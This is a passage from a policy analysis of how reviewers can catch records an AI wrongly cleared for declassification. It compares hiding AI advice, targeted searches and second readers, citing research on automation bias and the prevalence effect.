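Hiding the advice looks like the best option for an agency that already reads everything, since reviewers catch 0.8 more misses in the same time. With the targeted search, they catch as many misses as they would by reading the whole batch with advice, in less than a third of the time. But the targeted search depends heavily on how well the agency can guess where the misses are. With a random sample of 200, reviewers would catch only about 0.7.

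The second reader catches about 0.6 more missed records for 1,000 more readings, or roughly one for every 1,700. By the earlier method for setting thresholds, this is worthwhile only if a wrongful release is at least as bad as the burden of 1,700 reviews, as it may well be for a cable that names an informant. More reading also leads to more needless withholding. If one reader objects to 3% of harmless records, reading all the cleared records would put about 27 at risk of being wrongly withheld, compared with about six in the targeted search.

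The assumed effect of wrong advice may be too small. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a simulated AI. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. At those rates, people who read every record with the advice on screen would catch only 0.8 to 1.8 of the four misses, and hiding the advice would matter much more.

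The 80% detection rate for unaided readers is probably too high as well, because people miss more targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that detection suffers even when 2% of cases contain a target, and only 0.4% of the cleared records here are exempt. If unaided readers caught 50% of the misses, reading everything without advice would catch two of the four, and the targeted search would catch 1.5.

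A targeted search on the same scale would cover about 21,600 of State's 97,000 unread cables from 1998. People handled about 24,300 cables that year, so the search would nearly double their work.
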